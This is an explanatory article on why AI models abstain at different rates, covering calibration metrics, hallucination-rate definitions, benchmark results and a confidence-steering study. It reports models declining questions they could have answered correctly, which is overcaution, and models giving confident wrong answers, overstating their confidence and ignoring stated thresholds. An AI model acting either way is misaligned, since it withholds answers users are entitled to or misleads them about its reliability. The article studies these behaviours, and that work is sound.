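# Why language and vision models say "I don't know" at different rates, and what this shows about their calibration

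## What counts as abstaining, and what calibration means

An AI model abstains when it declines to commit to an answer because it lacks the knowledge or evidence for one, most plainly by saying "I don't know." Researchers study abstention mostly in language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and in vision-language models, which take images as well as text and reply in text. On the same set of questions, some models abstain more than half the time and others almost never. This difference is only loosely related to calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, because a model that often declines may be good at separating what it knows from what it doesn't, or it may just decline often.

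### Three outcomes

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall from the firm Artificial Analysis, uses this question to explain its marking: what is the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place? The answer is 24.8. A model that replies "28.0 million Btu per short ton" has guessed wrong, while a model that replies that it is not certain of the exact value without a reliable source or table has abstained.

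A model can respond to a question with a single right answer by giving a correct reply, giving a wrong reply or abstaining. (Jackson and colleagues add a grade, partly correct, for replies such as "25".) The abstention rate is the share of all questions on which the model abstains, and coverage is the share it answers. Accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly, while accuracy on answered questions is the share of its attempted answers that are correct. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right.

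OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the outcomes for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows below are calculated from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained (abstention rate) | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 46% | 24% |
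| Hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |

On accuracy alone o4-mini comes out two points ahead. It also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

However, more abstention does not always go with better answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 questions selected and cleaned up from the same set. Claude Opus 4 answered 35.5% of them and got 54.1% of those right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98.9% and got 55.9% of those right. Claude Opus 4 may have been able to answer fewer questions correctly and so declined sensibly, or it may have declined many that it could have got right. The results alone don't show which, because an abstention leaves no answer to mark.

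### Missing facts, unanswerable questions and refusals

A model that abstains on the heating value of coal coke lacks a fact that exists. Other questions can't be answered from the available material. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight, which no amount of medical knowledge can supply. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, sorted into six overlapping scenarios: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the facts may have changed since the model's training, the answer depends on personal viewpoint, the context lacks a key detail, or the user's intent is unclear. When the facts have changed, an answer exists but the model lacks it, so the line between a missing fact and an unanswerable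 question is not perfectly sharp.

The distinction still matters because researchers have to check the two kinds of abstention differently. When a question has a known answer, they can forbid the model to abstain and mark the answer it gives. Moon (2026) does this with twelve versions of small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. If the forced answer is right, the model's earlier "I don't know" was a false abstention, meaning that the model declined a question it could have answered. When a question is unanswerable, no forced answer could be right, so abstaining is the correct reply. Success with one sort of question also doesn't carry over to another. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never abstained when they should have on a set of medical questions.

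Refusing a harmful request is different from abstaining, although the two can look the same. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, define safety refusal as declining a harmful or disallowed request for safety reasons, even when the model is able to comply. They define epistemic abstention as declining because the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. Steering experiments, which alter a model's internal activity, suggest that the two are distinct but not independent. Usage varies, however. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats safety refusal as one kind of abstention, alongside abstention over ambiguous queries and over the limits of a model's knowledge. It also discusses work that uses "knowledge-based refusal" for roughly what others call abstention. The narrower usage, which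 excludes safety refusal, is better for questions about calibration, since a safety refusal doesn't show whether the model would have answered correctly.

### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a model answers ten questions with 70% confidence in each answer. If seven are right, its confidence matches its accuracy. If four are right, the model is overconfident, and if nine are right, it is underconfident. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that a model's stated confidence should match its rate of correct answers. Ten questions are too few to tell in practice, because a well-calibrated model will sometimes get five or nine right by luck.

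Real answers come at many levels of confidence. Researchers therefore sort them into bins, for instance all answers held at between 90% and 100%, and compare confidence with accuracy bin by bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

In this formula, N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those answers that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. The sum runs over all bins, and perfect calibration gives 0.

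In another set of ten answers, the model gives five a confidence of 95% and gets four of them right. It gives the other five a confidence of 75% and gets one right. Accuracy is 80% in the upper bin and 20% in the lower, so the gaps are 15 and 55 points. Each bin has half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.35. The model is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 85% and only half of its answers right.

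Its confidence is still useful, because the right answers are mostly at the higher level. This second property is called discrimination, and its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs and the lower in one, and the other eight are ties, so AUROC is 20/25, or 0.80.

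Relabeling every 95% as 80% and every 75% as 20% lowers the ECE to zero but leaves AUROC at 0.80, because the order of the answers doesn't change. Conversely, a model that puts 50% on every answer and gets half of them right has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help in choosing which questions to decline.

Measurements of real models show the same split. Moon compared four families of open models before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model towards replies that raters prefer. On multiple-choice questions, ECE rose by 0.06 to 0.13, while AUROC changed by less than 0.02. If a model abstains below a fixed confidence level, this kind of change hardly alters which questions it would give up first, but it does alter how many it abstains on.

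### Where the confidence figure comes from

All of this presupposes a number for the model's confidence. Researchers have several ways of obtaining one, and the results can disagree.

The most direct way to measure a language model's confidence is to use its token probabilities. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. This works less well for free text, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and the probability is spread over them. Token probabilities can also be a poor guide in models that reason at length before they answer. Moon averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens in one such model, OLMo 3 Think, and found an AUROC of 0.45 on 100 questions, which is about chance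 level. Its base model reached 0.89 on the same questions. One plausible reason is that the reasoning has already fixed the wording of the answer, right or wrong, before the model gives it.

Verbal confidence is the figure a model gives when asked how confident it is. It requires no access to the model's internals, so it works with any commercial system. These figures tend to bunch near the top of the scale. After each model answered, Moon asked it for the probability that its answer was correct. In nine of the twelve versions, at least 84% of the figures were 0.9 or higher, but the models got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when the prompt forbade abstention.

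In P(True), a method Moon credits to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the "yes" option rather than the model's written reply. In a variant called P(IK), for "I know", the researcher asks the model whether it knows the answer before it has given one. In Moon's tests, P(True) ranked answers moderately well, with AUROC between 0.66 and 0.83. Moon cautions that the raw figure can be read as a probability of being correct only after it has been adjusted using answers already marked right or wrong.

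The last method is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Answers that vary this much are good evidence that the model was guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model can repeat a mistake. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered two or three every time, but the correct count is one.

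### Counting abstentions

An abstention rate also depends on which replies count as abstentions. The simplest method is phrase matching, in which a program searches each reply for wordings such as "I don't know". It takes little computation and is repeatable, but it misses many abstentions. Moon compared two methods with human-checked labels on 240 randomly chosen replies. A rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence agreed with the labels on 83.8% of the replies, and a second language model acting as grader agreed on 97.1%. Phrase matching can also count replies that are not abstentions, such as when a model expresses doubt while it reasons and then gives a definite answer. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compiled 102 uncertainty phrases from models' written reasoning, but used a language-model grader to decide whether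 a model had finally abstained.

Most recent benchmarks do the same, and their graders have their own problems. The judge in AbstentionBench matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Its prompt, reprinted in *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), allows only a yes or a no, which is awkward when a reply both abstains and answers. Lim and colleagues found many such replies, in which the model rejected a question's premise but still supplied a figure. They had their judge record separately whether the reply abstained and whether it attempted an answer. The judge agreed with human annotators on abstention 89% of the time. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out tasks, the judge at first failed to recognise partial abstention, where the system blocks the problematic step and completes the safe ones.

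A multiple-choice option such as "I don't know" removes the need to interpret whether an answer counts as abstaining, but it may also change the model's behaviour. Moon cites work by Ling and colleagues (2026) in which adding an "Unknown" option inflated abstention on true/false questions.

Hedged answers cause the most disagreement. Haas and colleagues give their grader worked examples about the names of Barack Obama's children. The reply "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" counts as correct because it commits to the right answer. A reply that offers three possible pairs of names and picks none counts as an abstention, and one that tentatively suggests the name James counts as wrong. AbstentionBench has a broader definition, under which voicing uncertainty or caveats can make a reply an abstention, so its judge could reasonably code the first reply as an abstention.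 The human raters in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) judged any reply that committed to one or more candidate answers on its content, so the reply with three pairs of names would apparently not count as an abstention. They coded hedging separately, and at first their agreement on it was poor. The label "hedging rate" in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) is also misleading, because it refers to the share of questions not attempted, and a hedged reply that commits to an answer is an attempt.

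Graders can also count wrong answers as abstentions. According to *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test in the style of SimpleQA, the original SimpleQA grader too often marked irrelevant answers and garbled text as "not attempted" instead of wrong. This would make a model that produces nonsense look cautious.

These choices can change a model's measured abstention rate a lot. For the released version of OLMo 3, Moon's grader gave an abstention rate of 70% and the first-sentence rule gave 62%, and the two disagreed on 207 of 1,000 replies. For one version of SmolLM3, the rates were 12% and 0.2%, because the model almost never opened a reply by saying it could not answer. When Moon told the models to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain", the two methods disagreed on 1% of replies or less, but the models also abstained far more often.

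## How far abstention rates differ between language models

Grading choices can change a model's abstention rate a lot, but they don't explain most of the difference between current models. AA-Omniscience gives every model the same questions, instruction and grading rules, yet its hallucination rates in autumn 2026 ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including abstentions.

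### How AA-Omniscience works

The first version of the test (v1), from November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system running on GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources and to filter out ambiguous or easy ones. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as the name of the county that contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. Obscure questions are useful for measuring abstention because a model that can answer nearly every question correctly has little reason to abstain.

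Models answer without search or other tools. The same prompt instructs every model to give only the answer, or to make clear that it doesn't know, since that is better than a wrong answer. The prompt doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than abstaining.

A second model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. A reply of "I don't know" followed by two possible names counts as an abstention. The rules are stricter for version numbers, so "1.5" counts as wrong rather than partly correct if the answer is 1.5.0.

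Two scores come out of these grades. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, then

Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. It runs from −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that never answered would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer. No model came close to abstaining on every question. The highest abstention rate was 58% and the next highest was 35%.

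Artificial Analysis replaced v1 with v1.1 in October 2026. It removed the public questions and those that no longer separated good models from better ones, added new questions, and revised ambiguous or faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new set has 3,000 questions, all private, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Index scores fell by only two points on average, but some hallucination rates changed much more. Argon's rate fell from 15% on v1 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) to 4% on v1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's fell from 51% to 50%.

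The repaired questions may account for part of Argon's drop. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as hallucinating, and these false errors make up a larger share of the total for a model that makes few real ones. Whatever caused the drop, v1 and v1.1 rates can't safely be compared.

### Rates in late 2026

The table gives v1.1 results and each model's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering. Artificial Analysis published the results for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The results for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the firm's running results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as it stood in early December. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the published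 ones.

| Model (effort) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 65–77%* | 59% | 14–21%* | 9–14%* |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 57%* | 12%* | 9%* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65%* | 50% | 17%* | 17%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5%* | 37%* |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2%* | 50%* |

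Opus 5.5 has an index of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which means it gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right. If c is its accuracy in percent, then c − 0.5 × (100 − c) = 48, so its accuracy is about 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra has only a range because its accuracy is known only to rank below that of Fable 5.2 and above that of every other model. The last column is an upper limit on the abstention rate, since it includes partly correct answers.

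Argon seems to decline around half of the questions, and Fable 5.2 fewer than one in ten. Fable 5.2 gets 31 percentage points more of the questions right and about ten points more wrong, which gives it a higher score on the index, 67 against Argon's 46. However, Argon gives more than 20 right answers for each wrong one, while Fable 5.2 gives between six and seven, so Argon could be the better choice where a wrong answer does a lot of damage.

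Differences this large are very unlikely to be noise. Artificial Analysis tests each model only once, but Jackson and colleagues ran v1 ten times on a sample of models and found that index scores barely changed. Scores on the public and private questions of v1.1 also correlate closely (0.991 across 86 models). Small gaps are less reliable. Fable 5.2 missed only about 630 of the 3,000 questions, so its hallucination rate has a standard error of around two points, not counting any rounding in the published figures. There is no good reason to rank it above or below GPT-6.2 Astra on this measure.

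### What the hallucination rate leaves out

In OpenAI's 2025 SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of questions incorrectly and o4-mini answered 75% incorrectly. OpenAI calls this error rate the "rate of hallucination". Others use the phrase for the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which is 33% (26/78) for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% (75/76) for o4-mini.

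OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" to mean the plain error rate (26% and 75%). One model's "rate of hallucination" on the same test is therefore 26% or 33%, depending on who reports it.

In this comparison, o4-mini answered 51 more questions in every 100 and got two more right. If both models had learned the same facts, about 4% of the extra answers were right, hardly better than blind guessing on many kinds of question. They are different models, so this is only suggestive.

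Artificial Analysis's version of the hallucination rate can rise when a model learns more, because it divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right, gets 300 wrong and abstains on 300. Its rate is 300/600, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 200 of the questions it abstained on and still gets 300 wrong, the rate rises to 300/400, or 75%. Yet its overall accuracy has risen from 40% to 60%, and its accuracy on the questions it answers from 57% to 67%.

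In the table, Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 (57% against 50%) but gives fewer wrong answers (12% of all questions against 17%). A reader who mistook the hallucination rate for an error rate would rank the two models in the wrong order and think that Fable 5.2 is wrong more than half the time.

The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration either, because its formula doesn't include the model's confidence. Jackson and colleagues nevertheless credit the high score of Claude 4.1 Opus to "stronger calibration". A model that would get half of all questions right if it answered every one, but that decides by coin toss whether to answer, would on average get 25% right, get 25% wrong and abstain on 50%. Its hallucination rate would be 33%. gpt-5-thinking-mini has the same rate, and similar percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It's very unlikely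 that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains at random, but these counts alone can't rule it out.

The index can also hide differences in abstention. On v1, GPT-6 Astra scored 43 and Argon 42, even though Astra gave wrong answers to about 19% of all questions and Argon to about 8%. Astra got 63% right with a hallucination rate of 51%, and Argon got 50% right with a rate of 15%.

### Size and general ability

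On v1, Jackson and colleagues found a clear positive relation between accuracy and the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, but no such pattern for hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scores well behind the leaders on most tests of general ability, beat larger versions of Kimi K2 on the index because its hallucination rate was 51%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, the lowest at launch. The open model gpt-oss-120b had similar accuracy but guessed far more.

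Some very small models have among the lowest rates. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, at 1% on v1. On v1.1 in early December, LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, 8%, just behind two settings of Google's far larger Gemini 4 models. A 1% rate means MiniCPM5-1B answered at most 1% of all questions incorrectly. Unless it knows a surprising amount for its size, it must have declined nearly every question.

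OpenAI argues that abstaining when it lacks the answer could be easy for a small model. A model that has no ability in Māori can simply reply "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. The argument is sensible, but many small models that could abstain guess anyway, as o4-mini did.

General ability is no better a guide. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, but their hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience are 11% and 50%. Non-hallucination (one minus the hallucination rate) makes up 5% of the Intelligence Index, which gives Carbon an advantage of about two points. Without that component, Opus 5.5 would probably be slightly ahead. Jackson and colleagues had already found the same pattern on v1, where MiniMax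 M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on general tests but poorly on the AA-Omniscience index because they guessed so often.

### Versions and effort settings

The rate can change sharply from one version of a model to the next, which is consistent with neither size nor ability fixing it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92% on v1 at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51% and accuracy four points higher. Wrong answers fell from about 38% of all questions to 19%, while replies that abstained or were partly correct rose from about 3% to 18%. The higher accuracy shrank the rate's denominator, but that alone would have raised the rate, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

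Two months later the rate rose instead, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on v1.1, both at maximum effort. A smaller denominator may well have contributed, because a model that learned the answers to questions it used to decline would show a higher rate without making more mistakes. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 55%.

The rate also rose between Google's Argon and Carbon models, from 4% to 11%, but it is hard to call this a shift towards guessing. The share of questions on which the model abstained or gave a partly correct answer fell by about 13 percentage points, while right answers rose by ten points and wrong answers by just under three. By contrast, almost all of o4-mini's extra answers were wrong.

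Rates can differ even between builds with the same name. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed rates of 22% and 17% on v1 for two builds of xAI's Grok 4.20, both with reasoning switched on.

Effort settings have no consistent effect. Carbon's rate on v1.1 is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high. Unless its accuracy is much lower at medium effort, its wrong answers rise from around 2% of all questions to 5% when it reasons for longer. This may be because longer reasoning produces more candidate answers, and the model gives some of them when it would otherwise have abstained.

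Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, has about the same hallucination rate at each of its three highest settings. Its accuracy at those settings is 77%, 78% and 79%, and its index is 64, 65 and 67. These figures imply hallucination rates of about 57%, 59% and 57%, which are equal within rounding. An abstention or hallucination rate therefore applies only to a particular model version at a particular setting, and a figure quoted without the version and setting could be off by a factor of two or more.

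## Abstention as a confidence threshold

A model's confidence threshold is the level of confidence below which it abstains. One model may abstain more often than another on the same questions because it is less confident in its answers or because its threshold is higher. The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### The optimal threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth on average

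p − (1 − p) × L

points. This is better than abstaining only when p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L = 3 points and abstaining scores zero, the confidence threshold t is 0.75. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should answer. The AA-Omniscience index deducts one point for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 50%, and a half-point penalty would lower it to 33%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and a model should always guess.

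The rule comes from Chow (1970), who studied recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it with a penalty of 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and c for a rejection. The system should then reject an input when the most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less. This is the same rule on a different scale, with c = 1/(1 + L).

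A reward for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p on average, so answering beats abstaining when p is greater than t. Adding L to every score in the penalty scheme and dividing by 1 + L gives the scores in the reward scheme, and neither step changes which choice is better. With L = 3, abstaining scores 0.75. The 60% answer is then 0.15 points worse than abstaining and the 80% answer is 0.05 points better. Both differences are a quarter of those under the penalty scheme.

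The rule doesn't need perfect calibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, a system only has to determine whether the probability is above 0.8, not how far above. Calibration errors matter when they put an answer on the wrong side of the threshold. If a model has 80% confidence in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will give those answers at a 75% threshold and lose an average of 0.6 points on each.

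Chow assumed the system has the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule does poorly when the probability estimates are far off. Raising the threshold can solve the problem when the estimates are too high but still rank answers correctly, but no single threshold can make up for a bad ranking.

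### Free abstention in four models

Chow's rule describes how a system should abstain, but language models don't necessarily follow it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do with a four-phase experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In one, about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the wrong options include Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". The main analysis covers GPT-4o, a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next 80B and Gemma 3 27B.

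In phase 1 the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers took the token probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, then used 1,000 other questions to rescale these figures to bring them closer to the model's actual accuracy. They measured confidence before the models could abstain because an abstain option takes up some of the probability, so a later figure would partly reflect the decision they wanted to predict.

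Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included an instruction to be very careful, the phrase "better to be safe than sorry", and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%.

The table gives the results for all four models. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the published shares.

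| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstention rate | Accuracy on answered questions* | Declined questions it could have got right* | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 60% | 77% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 59% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 50% | 38% |

All four models made many false abstentions. GPT-4o got 637 questions right when it had to answer and 300 when it could abstain. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it could have got about 337 of the 566 questions it declined right. This is an estimate, because its preferred answer changed between the two phases on 18% of the questions.

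Whether GPT-4o was too cautious depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model would score 27.4 points per 100 questions by answering everything, but only 16.6 with its abstentions. If a wrong answer loses three points, it would score −45.2 by answering everything and −10.2 with its abstentions. The two policies score the same at a penalty of about 1.5 points. The prompt recommended caution but gave no penalty, so there was no correct abstention rate.

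To find each model's threshold, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve that relates confidence in phase 1 to abstention in phase 2. In simplified form it is

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − t) / τ))

where C is the model's confidence and t is the threshold, the level at which it abstains half the time. The third quantity, τ, is the policy temperature, which describes how gradual the change is around the threshold. GPT-4o's is about 20 percentage points. At 20 points above its threshold the model still abstains 27% of the time, and at 20 points below it abstains 73% of the time. Chow's rule would have a policy temperature of zero, with a sudden switch from abstaining to answering.

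Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than a question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how closely Wikipedia articles matched it. The standardised effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any of these other factors. This is good evidence that the model's abstentions depend on more than the kind of question it is asked.

The 77% threshold is less certain and is best treated as a rough figure. It comes from a fit that includes question difficulty as well as confidence, and the coefficients of the fit with confidence alone imply a threshold of about 56%. Difficulty hardly improved the fit, so including it shouldn't move the threshold by 20 points.

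### Steering confidence up and down

To test whether confidence causes abstention or only predicts it, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it answered questions in phase 3. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly favoured its answer over abstaining and 25 on which it favoured it only slightly. They used the difference in average activity between the two groups as a "high-confidence" direction, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activity on 500 other questions.

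Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40 of the network, it abstained on 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered under the low-confidence steering and 53.7% under the high-confidence steering. About half of the extra answers it gave under high-confidence steering were therefore right, so the abstentions that steering added or removed were not strongly concentrated on questions Gemma would have got wrong.

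Steering could have changed the model's confidence or how much confidence it needed before it answered. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each intermediate variable. They attributed 67% of steering's effect to shifted confidence, as probability moved between the abstain option and the real answers. They attributed 26% to a changed policy, meaning that the model's chance of abstaining changed at the same level of confidence.

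This split depends on a doubtful measure. The analysis defines the shift in confidence as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstain option's probability. Because the model chooses whichever option has the highest probability, this difference is nearly the same as the decision itself. The measure would explain much of the effect even if steering had only made the abstain option more or less likely. The steering direction has the same weakness, because the researchers used the gap between the best answer and the abstain option to choose the 50 questions from which they derived it. Phase 3 is strong evidence that this direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in the answer.

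### Stated thresholds

In phase 4 the researchers stated the threshold themselves. In the prompt, they asked the model to estimate the probability that its answer was right, but not to write the estimate down. The model was to answer if its estimate was above T% and choose option 5 if it was below. Option 5 now meant asking an "oracle" model for advice. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, and the stated threshold and its phase 1 confidence had about equally large effects. For each level of confidence C, the fitted curve gives an indifference point, the stated threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain:

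indifference point = scale × C + shift

The scale is the number of points the stated threshold must rise to offset a one-point rise in confidence. The shift moves the indifference point by the same amount at every level of confidence, and a negative shift means more abstention. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1, a shift of 0 and a policy temperature close to 0.

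GPT-4o has a scale of 1.80 and a shift of −97.6. When its confidence is 80%, its indifference point is 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46%, so it abstains half the time at a stated threshold of 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would answer at every stated threshold below 80%. GPT-4o's policy temperature is 31 points, so with the same confidence it would abstain about 75% of the time at a stated threshold of 80%.

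| Model | Scale | Shift | Policy temperature | Indifference point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% |

These indifference points apply to the hardest questions, because they leave out the effect of question difficulty, which was also part of the fit. DeepSeek looks close to ideal on those questions. For a question of average difficulty, its coefficients add about 21 points, which brings its indifference point to 97%. It answered such questions more readily than the instruction allowed.

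The prompt's wording may have encouraged abstention, since asking an oracle for help sounds more useful than giving up. But models don't always follow a stated threshold. With the original wording, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%, and the table shows its results with that prompt.

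### Separating confidence from the threshold

Kumaran and colleagues describe abstention as a two-stage process in which the model forms a level of confidence and then compares it with a threshold. A difference at either stage could explain why abstention rates in phase 2 ranged from 27% to 82%.

Gemma was the least accurate of the four models but abstained the least. Its low threshold can explain this. On Gemma's fitted curve, raising the threshold from 38% to DeepSeek's 74% would increase the chance of abstaining on a question from 27% to 73%. DeepSeek's actual abstention rate was 82%, so the threshold could account for most of the difference between the two models' rates.

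The difference in thresholds explains much less of the gap between Qwen and DeepSeek. They were about equally accurate and their thresholds were only seven points apart, but Qwen abstained on 44% of the questions and DeepSeek on 82%. Giving Qwen DeepSeek's threshold would raise its chance of abstaining from 44% to only about 51%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from DeepSeek's lower confidence figures. Both calculations are rough because they assume every question is typical.

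DeepSeek's raw probabilities were so overconfident that the researchers had to divide the scores behind them by 29.3, compared with 4.9 for Qwen. This pulls high confidence figures down, so DeepSeek's lower figures don't mean that it knew less. A different rescaling method could give a different threshold for the same abstentions, so how much of the abstention researchers attribute to confidence rather than to the threshold depends partly on how they measure confidence.

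The study also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. The model may have been very confident or had a very low threshold. The finding that confidence drives abstention applies only to models that abstained often enough to analyse.

Psychologists separate the same two causes with signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, and the criterion, c, is how much evidence they need before they act:

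d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is how often they act when they should, F is how often they act when they shouldn't, and z converts each of these proportions into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose one model answers 84% of the questions it would get right and 50% of those it would get wrong, while a second model answers 50% and 16%. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally good at telling the two kinds of question apart. However, the first model's criterion is −0.5 and the second's is +0.5. If each kind makes up half of the questions, the first model abstains on 33% of all questions and the second on 67%.

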